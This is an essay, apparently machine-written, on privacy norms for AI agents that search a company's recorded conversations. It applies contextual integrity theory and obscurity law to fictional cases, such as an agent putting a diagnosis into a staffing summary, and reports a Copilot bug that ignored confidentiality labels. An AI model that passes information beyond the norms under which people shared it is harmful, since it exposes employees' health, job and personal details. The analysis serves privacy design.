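# Information flow norms for AI agents that can search all of an organization's conversations

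## Agents that search an organization's recorded conversations

Much of what people tell each other at work is now recorded in chat messages, emails, and automatic transcripts of video meetings. People rarely went back to most of this text, because finding anything in it took patience and some idea of where to look. Employers now connect AI agents to it. An agent here is a system built on a language model that chooses its own searches and actions to complete a task. When someone asks it a question, it decides where to look, reads what it finds, searches again if necessary, and writes an answer. The recorded conversations and documents that the agent can search, together with the notes it has written from them, form an organization-wide memory.

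A new employee can ask an agent why the company dropped a supplier two years ago and get the reason within a minute, from a thread that no colleague would have remembered to forward. But if someone made a remark to three colleagues, the same search can show it to a fourth who was not in the conversation.

### What an organization records

Chat services hold several kinds of conversation. In Slack, one of the most common services, every member of the company's workspace can read an open channel, even without joining it. Slack calls these channels "public", meaning public within the company. Only members can read a private channel, and only the pair or small group in a direct message can read it. Companies can also share a channel with an outside partner, and each side gets its own indexed copy of the messages. A file is visible to anyone who can read a conversation where it has been posted.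 If someone sends a spreadsheet in a direct message and later posts it in an open channel, the whole workspace can find it.

An email is stored in the mailboxes of its sender and recipients rather than in a channel, and it reaches other people only if someone forwards it. Documents are kept on shared drives, where whoever sets up a folder decides who can open it, and often they made that decision once, years ago.

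Meetings are the newest addition to the conversations that agents can search. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists meetings, along with emails, files and chats, as work data that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software, can use. When an organization transcribes its meetings, the transcript is an unusual document because nobody composed it. It includes jokes, half-formed complaints and asides about absent colleagues as well as decisions.

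### From question to answer

An agent gets at all this through retrieval: finding stored records that match a question and placing their text before the model.

Before anyone asks a question, software builds an index and stores with each entry some indication of who may see it. Slack tags a message in an open channel with the workspace's identifier, and a direct message with the identifiers of the people in it. For private channels, it looks up the current membership at each search. Microsoft keeps one organization-wide index of the text files on SharePoint, its document store, but indexes each mailbox only for its owner. The resulting "memory" is therefore usually more like a set of overlapping collections, and each employee can reach a different part.

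The software can match a question to records by words or by meaning. A keyword search returns records that contain the words of the query. According to Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API*, a guide for developers who connect AI products to Slack, a keyword search for "plan" also finds "planning", but a search for "revenue" misses a message about profit.

Semantic search uses vectors to match text by meaning. Software turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same to the question and returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. In Microsoft's example, a user wants to find an email in which a colleague praised a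 vendor's design work. The search also matches related words such as "elated" and "amazed", so the user does not have to remember which one the colleague chose.

On Slack plans that include semantic search, the search method depends on how the query is phrased. "What is the status of project koho?" triggers a search by meaning, while "project Koho status" triggers a search by keyword. When searching by meaning, a person can name a topic without having to guess the words a colleague used. The topic can be a person, as in another of Slack's sample queries, which asks what Jennifer said last week about the quarter's goals.

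Next comes the permission filter. A permission is a technical right to open a record, set in software, and an access-control list is the list of people or roles that have permission to open it. For a private channel the list is simply the membership. For a payroll folder it may name a role, such as finance staff, so that access follows the job and not the person. The search software withholds every match that the person asking could not have opened by hand. Slack promises that its AI search will never surface a result that its regular search would not, and Microsoft applies the same rule to Copilot. (Some agents hold accounts of their own, and then the filter goes by the agent's permissions instead of the asker's.)

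Passages that get through the filter go into the prompt, the text the language model receives, along with the question. The model uses both to write its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This method doesn't train the model on the company's data. According to Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private*, the model receives only the content the task needs and retains none of it afterwards. When such an agent says something about a colleague, it is most likely drawing on a passage in its current prompt.

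An agent often repeats this loop several times. Slack's developer guide gives the example of a user who was talking to Jason about reporting yesterday and wants to know where they left off. The software first searches the staff directory, finds two Jasons and asks the user which one they mean. It then searches the previous day's messages in open channels, private channels, group messages and direct messages, and finds one match, which it retrieves with the messages just before and after it. It then fetches the whole thread, writes a summary and, at the user's request, posts a follow-up in the channel. The software chose which conversation to open and how much of it to read, after the user had typed one question and picked a name.

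An agent's answer may reach more people than the one who asked, because everyone who can read it is its audience. In an example from Anthropic's guide to Claude Tag, an agent that works inside Slack channels, one employee asks what is still open before a product launch. The agent reads 14 threads and a planning document, and its answer appears in a channel with 19 members.

### Searching records and reading notes

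Everything so far concerns raw records, which are the messages and files as people wrote them. Agents also write derived notes, which are summaries, facts or memory entries drawn from one or more records and kept for later use. Reading a derived note is a different act from searching.

According to Anthropic, Claude Tag keeps notes for each channel and for the whole workspace. Channel notes cover such things as who owns which task and what the group has decided, while workspace notes are meant for conventions that apply across the organization. The agent can write workspace notes from any open channel and reads them in every channel, including private ones. From a private channel, it can add only to that channel's own notes. It saves facts on its own as well as when people ask it to. Anyone in a channel can ask to see that channel's notes and have them corrected.

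An agent that searches raw records retrieves the original text each time. It can check the author's name, the date and the surrounding conversation, and the permission filter runs again, so a change in who may read the record takes effect. A note contains only what the agent chose to keep when writing it. Suppose three people argue about where to hold a conference, and one of them grudgingly gives in. The note may read "team chose Leeds". This is accurate and, for most purposes, better than the thread, but a later reader cannot tell from it who objected or how firm the decision was.

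Notes can also have different readers than the conversations they came from. If a company makes an open channel private, the notes Claude Tag wrote from it stay in the workspace notes, and the agent keeps reading them in other channels until an administrator deletes them.

Claude Tag also keeps transcripts of its work, which include the messages it read. Anthropic warns that deleting a message in Slack does not remove it from a transcript that already contains it.

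### How common such agents are

Microsoft publishes the most useful adoption numbers. On 29 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that customers were paying for more than 30 million Microsoft 365 Copilot licences. Some licences go unused. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) estimated that this was roughly seven percent of the company's commercial Microsoft 365 base, so most office workers on Microsoft's software did not yet have the paid version. But Microsoft said on the same call that nearly 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were already connecting agents to company data through its products, though that data includes business databases as well as messages and files.

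Daily Copilot users rose by nearly 50% in one quarter, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (28 October 2026). Microsoft did not give a new total, as Millward (2026) notes in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*.

Employers buy these tools because looking for things takes up a good deal of the working day. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which frequent users of AI at work reported spending less time on searching and writing than before. Microsoft cites a trial in England's National Health Service in which Copilot saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day. That figure comes from the seller and covers the whole assistant, including drafting, so it doesn't show how much of the saving came from search. Still, any limit on what an agent may read gives up some of the benefit users report.

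### Five cases at a fictional firm

Pellworth is a fictional company of 400 people that makes scheduling software for ferry operators. Its staff use open and private channels, direct messages, email, transcribed meetings and a shared drive. They can ask questions of an agent that searches all of these.

- In the promotion case, an engineer writes in an open channel that she has been struggling for weeks with the company's testing tool and asks for help. Eight months later her manager asks the agent to gather material for her promotion review, and the agent retrieves the message.
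- In the redundancy case, a director saves a restructuring plan in a folder that the whole company can open. An employee whose job the plan removes asks the agent for help with his goals for the next quarter, and the answer draws on the plan.
- In the sick-leave case, an employee explains an absence by telling his manager, in a direct message, what his doctor has diagnosed. The manager later asks the agent for a summary of staffing over the coming months, and the diagnosis appears in the summary, which other team leaders read.
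- In the departure case, an employee asks how much unused holiday she has, hands over two projects and declines every meeting after a certain date, and none of these records mentions leaving. A colleague who is planning next year's work asks the agent who will be available, and it puts the records together and answers that she is probably about to resign.
- In the pay-talk case, several employees compare their salaries in a chat channel. A manager who is preparing for the annual pay round asks the agent who has been discussing pay.

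The redundancy case resembles a comic sketch that circulated in December 2026. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes the sketch, in which an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help with her goals and learns from a file marked "Don't Share" that her job ends in February. Brenda and Pellworth are both fictional, but Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his firm had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. Zenity sells software for policing agents, so his claim is some evidence that such leaks happen but weak evidence of how often.

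Each of the five cases is about a flow, the passing of a piece of information about someone or something from a sender to a recipient. Information flow norms are the expectations people at work share about who may pass what kind of information about whom to whom, and on what terms. The questions are which of the flows that agents now make possible breach the norms under which people first shared the information, and which limits on access and retrieval would prevent those breaches without unacceptable drawbacks. For example, barring the agent from old messages in open channels would keep the engineer's request for help out of her promotion review, but it would also leave the new employee without an answer about the supplier.

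The question concerns ordinary, good-faith use. Pellworth's managers have everyday reasons for their questions, and the employee who reads about his own redundancy only wanted help with his goals. Tricking an agent into revealing records is a separate problem of computer security.

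## What makes an information flow appropriate

The employee in the sick-leave case wanted his manager to know his diagnosis but had no wish to tell the other team leaders. Contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech, attributes this difference to the flow of information. Under this theory, people respect privacy when they share information according to the norms of the setting it belongs to. Classifying facts as private or public doesn't capture the difference, because the diagnosis is the same whoever receives it.

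### Five parameters

Nissenbaum (2004) began *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* with surveillance in public places, where the leading accounts of privacy gave unsatisfying answers because a person on a street is already visible to everyone else on it. She applied to information the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres, each with its own principles of justice. She distinguished norms of appropriateness, which cover what information is fitting to reveal in a setting, from norms of distribution, which cover where it may go from there. Breaking either kind is enough for a breach, as Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. For example, it can be fitting to tell a manager about an illness and still wrong for the manager to repeat it.

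Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010) describes norms in finer detail, and the theory now has five parameters:

- the data subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a salary or a date of absence
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender passes the information on, such as in confidence, with consent or as the law requires

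This list refers to people by the roles they act in. Someone can be both a manager and a friend of the same colleague, and what they may properly ask that colleague depends on whether they are asking as a manager or as a friend.

The transmission principle is the least familiar parameter. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, illustrates it with a video camera in a public place. The camera removes a condition of reciprocity, because people on the street can no longer see who is watching them. Its owner may still say that nothing has changed, since passers-by could always see each other. Similarly, the Pellworth engineer who asked for help in an open channel could see which colleagues answered her, but she gets no sign that her manager's agent has read the message eight months later.

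An analyst must specify all five parameters, because omitting one makes the description ambiguous. For example, the question "May managers see health information?" cannot be answered until someone specifies whose information it is, who supplied it and on what terms. Nissenbaum cites two large surveys in which all five parameters affected people's judgments of invented scenarios.

### Judging a new practice

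Nissenbaum calls a setting's existing norms "entrenched". A flow that departs from them counts as a violation on its face, and the evaluator then decides whether the old norm or the new practice has the better moral case. The evaluator considers the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as autonomy and freedom of speech, and finally the purposes and values of the setting.

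Her medical example shows why she added the purposes of the setting. Employers would gain from knowing which applicants are healthy, some applicants would lose, and people can argue at length about whose interest matters more. But if patients expect their records to reach employers, some will lie to their doctors or stay away, which will make medicine less effective. The same reasoning can support sharing information against a patient's wishes, as when reporting an infectious disease to public health officials serves the purposes of medicine.

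In the book, the evaluator compares a new practice with the established one it disrupts. Nissenbaum has since dropped that requirement because many flows have no reasonable precursor. The evaluator can instead describe the new flow and directly assess how it affects interests, values and purposes. Agents that search a company's conversations may well create flows of this kind. Their closest precursor is perhaps a long-serving colleague who remembers everything, but such a colleague usually has some sense of what to leave out.

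### A rule for when a flow is allowed

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, expresses part of the theory in formal logic. Unlike a plain access-control list, its norms take account of who the information is about, how it travels, and what has happened before or must happen afterwards.

The logic has two kinds of norm. A positive norm permits a flow *if* some condition holds, and a negative norm permits it *only if* some condition holds. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, found both kinds in American law. A hospital may disclose health information if the purpose is treatment, which is a positive norm. With some exceptions, it may disclose a psychotherapist's notes only if the patient has authorized it, which is a negative one. They combine the norms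 like this:

maysend(*p*₁, *p*₂, *m*) = (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

Here *p*₁ is the sender, *p*₂ the recipient and *m* the message. The φ⁺ are the positive norms and the φ⁻ the negative ones, while ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". A flow is lawful when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm. A flow that violates a negative norm is therefore unlawful even if it satisfies a positive one. A flow that satisfies no positive norm is also unlawful, even if nothing forbids it.

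DeYoung and colleagues formalized every clause about transmitting information in two laws, one on health records and one on financial records. By their preliminary estimate, software could enforce 47 of the 84 health clauses and 12 of the 15 financial clauses with little or no auditing of individual transmissions. One of the harder clauses depends on whether a hospital suspects that a death resulted from a crime, which software cannot determine from the message.

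Blocking too much is also a failure under the theory, although *privacy* in the ordinary sense suggests holding information back. *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) points out that a patient who could not tell a doctor about an illness would suffer a violation too. At Pellworth, an agent that refused to tell the manager when the sick employee was due back would get a norm wrong.

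### The sick-leave case

With the parameters in the order sender, recipient, subject, type and transmission principle, the employee's original message is the flow

(employee, his manager, the employee, diagnosis, in confidence to explain an absence).

The flow that the agent makes possible is

(manager through the agent, other team leaders, the employee, diagnosis, in a staffing summary without his consent).

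The two flows have different senders, recipients and transmission principles, but the same subject and type of information. A filter that looked only for medical words would therefore treat them alike. It would either let the diagnosis through to the team leaders or stop the employee from telling his manager.

Either the manager or the agent could be considered the sender, since the manager asked for a summary and the agent chose what went into it. According to *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026), participants at a June 2026 research meeting on contextual integrity thought that agents complicate the older picture of senders and receivers. Here the flow is inappropriate in either case, because neither the manager nor the agent had permission to tell the team leaders.

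To apply the formal rule, suppose that Pellworth has these three norms:

- An employee may tell his manager why he is absent. (positive)
- A manager may tell other team leaders when someone will be away. (positive)
- Anyone who learns a colleague's medical details in confidence may pass them on only with that colleague's consent. (negative)

The original message satisfies the first positive norm, and the negative norm doesn't restrict it, since the employee is talking about himself. The retrieved flow is inappropriate because neither positive norm covers telling team leaders a diagnosis, and because the negative norm forbids it without consent. If only the type of information changed, from the diagnosis to the dates of absence, the norm about absences would permit the flow, the negative norm wouldn't apply, and the team leaders would still get what they need for planning.

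The breach occurs when the summary reaches people other than the manager. The manager already knew the diagnosis, so a summary that only the manager saw would have shared it on the same terms as before.

The new flow still seems unjustified at the second stage. It leaves the employee worse off and gives the team leaders almost nothing, since they can plan with dates alone. It also works against the purposes of the setting. A manager needs honest explanations of absences to arrange cover or lighter duties, and employees who expect their explanations to circulate will give vaguer ones. An infectious illness could change the result, at least for colleagues who had been exposed, though a warning to them might not need to name the employee.

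### Secrecy, business confidentiality and need-to-know

Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy means stopping information from flowing. On her account, an employee who tells his manager about an illness has given up no privacy. At the 2026 meeting, Sophia Wushanley of the University of Michigan defended a view closer to the everyday one. She argued that privacy often does restrict information, and that people should admit this and weigh the restriction against goods such as public safety. On either view, an employer deciding what an agent may retrieve has to weigh much the same things.

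Business confidentiality is a different matter because it protects the company. Nissenbaum (2007) describes contextual integrity as an account of the transfer of personal information, and doesn't offer it even as a full definition of privacy. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in simulated office tasks, treats it as a privacy failure when an agent reveals the price at which its user would walk away from a negotiation. That leak could cost a company a good deal of money, but the theory doesn't cover it because a walk-away price isn't information about a person.

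The five-part form still works for company secrets if the company is named as the subject or the subject is left blank. One can still ask who may tell whom about a price, and on what terms. The second stage works less well for these secrets. The reasons for guarding a price are mostly commercial, and the company can drop them whenever it likes, but it can't in the same way drop its duty to keep confidential what an employee said about his illness.

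The restructuring plan in the redundancy case is a business secret, and its line about one man's job is also information about him. When he reads that line himself, the company has lost confidentiality, but it would be odd to say that he has lost privacy. If a colleague had found the line first, both would have been lost.

Need-to-know is a rule about who may receive information, and software can enforce it fairly directly. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), a design for retrieving documents in organizations such as clinics, lets a nurse open a sensitive record only if nurses in general may read that kind of record *and* this nurse is assigned to this patient. Documents about the organization rather than a person require no assignment. Need-to-know often gives the same answer as privacy norms, but not always. Pellworth's planners would find it useful to know who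 is about to resign, but that doesn't entitle them to find out. Conversely, people mention that a colleague ran a marathon without wronging anyone, even though nobody needs to know it.

### Objections

Starting from entrenched norms seems to favor custom, and Nissenbaum accepts the description "conservative" for this starting point. She argues that settled norms usually represent a compromise between many interests, and she relies on the second stage to let good new practices through. She also concedes that a custom may have lasted because it suits the powerful. One of her examples of an ordinary norm is that people do not ask coworkers about their salaries. That norm arguably serves the employer better than the staff, and only the second stage could show this.

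In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis fears the reverse, that customs will change too easily. Writing about companies and consumers in court, he argues that a company that changes its practices slowly enough never departs noticeably from what people expect, and that once expectations have shifted, they become the new standard. Employers could do the same with agents by connecting them to open channels one year, private channels the next and meeting transcripts after that. Participants at the 2026 meeting used the term "context gaming" for a related move, in which an organization shapes people's expectations so that a doubtful flow seems acceptable.

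This objection is largely right about the first stage. Holding each record to the norms in force when people shared it would protect old messages, but not messages written after everyone had got used to the agent. For those, the evaluator has to rely on purposes instead. However accustomed engineers have become to the agent, the evaluator can still ask whether they will keep seeking help in open channels if their questions turn up in promotion reviews. Diamantis leaves open the possibility that every rival theory might do worse.

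Another difficulty is that one setting can be described in several ways, each with its own norms. Nissenbaum compares searching the web with research in a public library, where librarians keep borrowing records confidential. Diamantis replies that Google would call its users customers. He adds that he had to show his driving licence to get a card at his own library, so by the same comparison Google could demand identification from everyone who searches.

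Such overlaps are common in offices. The engineer's message belongs to a setting in which colleagues help each other and admitting difficulty is normal. Her promotion review belongs to appraisal, where a manager should look at all the relevant evidence. Under the formal rule, a negative norm against using requests for help in appraisals would override any positive norm about gathering evidence. But whoever wrote that negative norm would already have settled the conflict. In her book, Nissenbaum offers no general method for resolving conflicts between settings and leaves them to case-by-case judgment. Diamantis suggests that the theory could give priority to one party's view of the setting, such as the data subject's, though he thinks this would mean giving up part of what defines the theory. For an employer writing rules for an agent, that tradeoff may be worthwhile.

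The promotion case also exposes a gap in the parameters. The manager could always read the open channel, so the sender, recipient, subject and type of information can all stay the same while the *use* changes. Anupam Datta, who co-wrote the 2006 paper, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". DeYoung and colleagues had already built purposes into their logic because purposes appear so often in the laws they were translating.

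Finally, most norms at work are unwritten. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that the formal version of contextual integrity assumes explicit norms, well-known contexts and a definite role for each participant. Online social networks have none of these, and a company chat channel that mixes jokes, project updates and complaints is fairly similar. Nissenbaum would say that an unwritten norm is still a norm, which people can discover by observing or asking. That reply addresses the philosophical objection better than the practical problem that software can't apply a norm nobody has put into words.

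Sometimes there is no norm to discover. According to Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, comparing a flow with the norms can show that it conforms, that it breaches one, or that no norm covers it. In the last two cases, the evaluator moves to the second stage. The departure case may belong in the last group, because Pellworth's staff probably never formed an expectation about software that infers a resignation from holiday balances and declined meetings. Under the theory, the evaluator then has a list of things to consider but no ready verdict.

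### The theory in language-model research

Researchers who study language models now use contextual integrity to assess privacy. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, welcome this interest but argue that existing work applies the theory inadequately. They check earlier studies against four tenets they consider fundamental, and warn that departing from these can lead to wrong conclusions and flawed privacy designs. They also object to careless experiments. A model's judgment of a flow can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of listed options, so a single run may reveal little about how the model judges flows in general.

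This complaint predates language models. *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024) found that studies of how people use computers mostly identify which flows people think appropriate and rarely evaluate those flows with the full framework. Diamantis cites an earlier survey of computer science papers, none of which based its technical work on the theory's evaluative side.

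In *CI-Work*, the test with the walk-away price, Fu and colleagues change the theory in two ways. They include business secrets, and they treat the task that a user assigns to the agent as the transmission principle. Nissenbaum uses that term for a constraint on the flow, such as confidence or consent, and a task is not obviously one. The employee told his manager about the diagnosis in confidence, and asking an agent for a staffing summary doesn't alter that. The test is still useful for measuring whether agents hold back what its designers labelled sensitive, but that label covers more than privacy.

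In *Privacy Bias in Language Models*, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2026) distinguish a model's judgments from the norms. They measure how appropriate various flows are according to the model's responses, compare the result with an expected value, and treat a gap as a possible sign of a violation. The expected value has to come from outside the model. Thornton and colleagues make the same point about access to documents. They describe contextual integrity as a way to test a flow against an established norm, and say that a person or body with the authority to do so has to set that norm.

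## Why permission to read does not settle the matter

Many employers would reply that they have already set the norms, because every record they hold has an access-control list. If the whole of Pellworth can open the folder with the restructuring plan, then the employee who learned of it from the agent saw nothing that the company had closed to him. Spelled out, this defence has two premises and a conclusion:

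1. The agent shows people only what they may already open.
2. The permissions express the organization's decision about who should know what.
3. Therefore the agent discloses nothing new.

### What the agent may open

The first premise holds for Microsoft 365 Copilot, apart from software faults, because Microsoft limits it to what the signed-in user is allowed to open. The premise can fail for agents that have their own accounts, because those agents may be able to open records that the person asking cannot.

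In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that an error had let Copilot Chat expose confidential information, which suggests that even Microsoft wants Copilot to check more than whether a user has permission to read something. Companies can label emails and files "Confidential" and set a rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of the rule when it was working. The author sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

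On 21 January, customers began reporting that Copilot was ignoring the rule for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft attributed the problem to a code error in an advisory on 3 February, and was rolling out a fix a week later.

Users had written the emails that Copilot wrongly summarized, so Microsoft could say that nobody had gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". The same statement, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, conceded that Copilot should have excluded this content. Microsoft therefore had a fault to fix even though the users had permission to read the emails.

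The harm was probably small, but the rule is useful even for a person's own emails. A manager who asks for a staffing summary may not notice that one line comes from a confidential message he sent to the personnel department, and may then forward the summary.

Microsoft explains that when such a rule applies, Copilot can still link to the file, which the user can open and read elsewhere. An employer that uses these labels has therefore already accepted that someone may be allowed to read a file but not to have an agent summarize it.

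### What the permissions record

The second premise assumes that somebody made a decision. Microsoft's guidance on oversharing contains a good deal of evidence against this. In a Microsoft blog post, *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) defines internal oversharing as employees having access to more information than their roles require, and attributes most of it to configuration rather than malice. For example, a site's privacy setting may admit everyone in the organization, or a folder's permissions may not match those of the site that contains it. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks organizations encounter when they introduce Copilot.

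Staff add to the problem without noticing. Microsoft's 2024 guidance says that people don't always check who can open a folder before saving a file there, and that some prefer sharing with large groups to naming individuals. When a link works for the whole company, Copilot automatically gets access to its contents, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricting Access is The Most Important Step in a Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* notes that employees who change departments may also keep old permissions and forget about them, while Copilot continues to use them.

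Some employees now choose for themselves what an agent can reach. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,100 workers by the company Clutch. Nearly two thirds had tried to build an agent, and about half of the agents they built had access to employee or personnel data. The survey is commercial and the share is rough, but few of those employers can have first decided who should know what.

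In the redundancy case, somebody once opened the folder to the whole company, perhaps to share holiday calendars. The director later saved the plan there, possibly without checking who could see it. The company's leaders also chose when and how to tell the people affected. Only this last choice was about who should learn of the redundancies, and the access-control list doesn't record it. In the comic sketch about Brenda, the file's name, "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share", is better evidence of the company's wishes than the folder's permissions, but a permission filter ignores it.

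Pellworth's agent worked as designed. Early notice may help the employee by giving him time to look for another job. But he would normally have heard the news from his manager, in person and once the plan was final. Instead he read it in the agent's answer about goals, and he had nobody to ask whether the plan was still current or what he would be paid. Any colleague who asked about the team's plans could have found out before he did.

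The premise holds for some records. Someone at Pellworth presumably thought hard about who could open the payroll folder, but that doesn't mean anyone gave the same thought to every folder that happens to be open.

### Effort as a safeguard

Even if every permission were deliberate, the agent could still disclose something new. A permission determines only who can read a record, and how many people actually read it depends on how hard it is to find.

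If *n* people may open a file and each has a chance *p* of coming across it in a given month, the expected number of readings over *t* months is *n* × *p* × *t*. Suppose, using invented figures, that 400 people have permission to open Pellworth's restructuring plan. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of finding it by browsing folders, the expected number over six months is 0.24, so most likely nobody reads it. If the agent draws on the plan to answer ordinary questions about the coming quarter, the monthly chance might be 1 in 50, and the expected number rises to 48 with no change in permissions.

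American lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity, a phrase the Justice Department used while litigating *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. A CBS correspondent and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal histories of four members of one family, whose company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of three after their deaths but refused to release any for the fourth, Charles Medico. The journalists wanted only matters of public record, and they argued that Medico had almost no privacy interest in events already disclosed to the public. Their argument is close to the employer's argument about files that staff can already open.

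The Court rejected this. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, archives and police stations around the country and a computerized summary held in one place. It also reasoned that the government would not have spent money compiling and indexing these histories if the information had been freely available. Similarly, an employer pays for an agent because its records are hard to search, so it can't easily claim that the agent doesn't change who learns what.

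The opinion also discusses *Department of Air Force v. Rose* (1976), which is closer to the case of a company channel. The Air Force Academy had posted summaries of its honour-code cases on 40 squadron bulletin boards, usually without names, and had told cadets to read them only if necessary. When law students asked for the summaries, the Court still considered the cadets' privacy, even though the summaries had already been posted. Many cadets might never have worked out whom a summary described, or might have forgotten, and the Court took seriously the risk that former colleagues would recognize someone years later. It approved releasing the summaries without identifying details, but only if removing those details was enough to protect privacy.

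Both decisions interpret a law about releasing government records to outsiders, so neither governs what a company shows its own staff. Medico's case also concerned a compiled history, which raises further problems. Still, both decisions support the idea that open records can differ in how available they are.

Hartzog and Stutzman (2013) define obscurity on the internet more exactly: information is obscure if it lacks one or more of the factors that people need to discover or understand it. They name four such factors, which apply as follows to the message in which Pellworth's engineer asked for help with the testing tool.

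| Factor | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Search visibility | Her manager needs the right keyword or a rough date | A general question about her work is enough |
| Unprotected access | Everyone at Pellworth can open the channel | No change |
| Identification | Her name is on the message | No change |
| Clarity | The reader has to work out the jargon and the context | The agent explains them, not always correctly |

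The access-control list controls only access, while the agent changes search visibility and clarity.

A 2013 essay from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, argues that the effort of finding obscure information deters less committed searchers, though determined ones with the right tools will always get through. Bargury, the Zenity co-founder, told John that the designers of company systems relied on this deterrent. They assumed that enough friction would put off overly curious people, but agents do not get frustrated or tired. The employee in the redundancy case wasn't even curious, and before the agent he would have had to go looking for the plan to find it.

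The same friction also hid things that people needed, such as the reason for dropping the supplier, so an employer has no reason to preserve all of it and can choose where to keep some. Hartzog and Selinger (2015), in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity*, recommend adding friction to limit government surveillance, through legal procedures such as warrants or technologies such as encryption. Hartzog and Selinger (2026), in *On the Right to Obscurity*, complain that American privacy law has largely failed to protect obscurity, which they consider the most common form of privacy. An employer can decide which old messages should stay hard to find without waiting for the law to change.

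### Repairing the permissions

An employer might say that if its permissions are a mess, it should simply fix them. Microsoft recommends "just enough access", under which each person can open only the information their job requires. Microsoft's tools include reports of how many people can open a site, reviews in which site owners remove unneeded access, and a setting that hides a whole site from Copilot without changing the site's permissions. Office 365 for IT Pros advises restricting access early in a deployment to give administrators time to work out the other controls.

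Estimates of the work involved differ. Microsoft (2025) told the firms that install its software that controlling oversharing sometimes lets an organization deploy Copilot to everyone in two to four weeks. It has also said that a company may have hundreds or thousands of SharePoint sites to assess. According to Minasyan, the default risk assessment covers the 100 most active sites each week, so it could miss a restructuring plan on a rarely used site unless an administrator set up a custom assessment. Even after an organization corrects its permissions, they start to go wrong again the next time someone saves a file in a convenient place.

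Fixing the permissions is still worth doing, and it would have resolved the redundancy case. With the plan restricted to the directors, the agent couldn't have used it to answer anyone else. But it wouldn't help in the promotion case, where the engineer's manager has good reason to be in the channel, or in the sick-leave case, where the employee sent the message to his manager himself.

Those two cases resist repair because of what a permission is. An access-control list answers a question about one person *u* and one record *r*:

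may(*u*, *r*) = yes or no

A person's purpose in reading a record can change from one occasion to the next. The engineer's manager might open her message in March to help her with the testing tool, and again in November to assess her for promotion. The access list depends only on the person and the record, so it must permit both readings or neither. Removing the manager from the channel would keep the message out of the promotion review, but the engineer would also lose his help.

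The sick-leave message raises another problem because it contains both the dates the team leaders need and the diagnosis they don't. Permission to read applies to the whole message, and it doesn't limit what the manager passes on once he has read it.

The rule could include a purpose *z*, giving may(*u*, *r*, *z*), and software could easily store it. But the value of *z* can't come from the file, since people open the same file for many reasons. Either the person asking has to declare a purpose, or the agent has to infer one from the question. The rule would then control requests, and to write it, the employer would have to decide when it may reuse information for a new purpose.

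### The case for open channels

Closing records also has drawbacks. Taken literally, "just enough access" would hide the thread about the dropped supplier from the new employee, because they could probably do the job without it. Microsoft acknowledges in its guidance that many companies have legitimate reasons to share some data widely.

Shopify, which makes software for online shops, instead lets employees read and search every conversation their colleagues have with its agent, River. River works in Slack and takes requests only in open channels. If an employee sends it a direct message, River declines and suggests creating a public channel. In one 30-day period in 2026, Shopify counted 59,918 sessions with River in 5,170 channels. Shopify also looks for patterns in the transcripts and uses them to update River's instructions, so that a fix one person worked out is available to the next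 person with the same problem.

Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, sets out the reasoning in *Learning on the Shop floor* (2026), a message to all staff. He compares River's channels to the workshop where he learned programming as an apprentice by watching more experienced people. In his example, a support engineer sees a colleague in another channel get River to find the right log query, and does the same the next day. Over two months, River's merge rate, the share of its proposed code changes that Shopify accepts, rose from 36% to 77%. Lütke says Shopify didn't retrain or replace the model, and credits people who watched River get stuck and wrote down what it should have known. Without a comparison group, it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from openness and how much from the attention any new tool gets in its first months.

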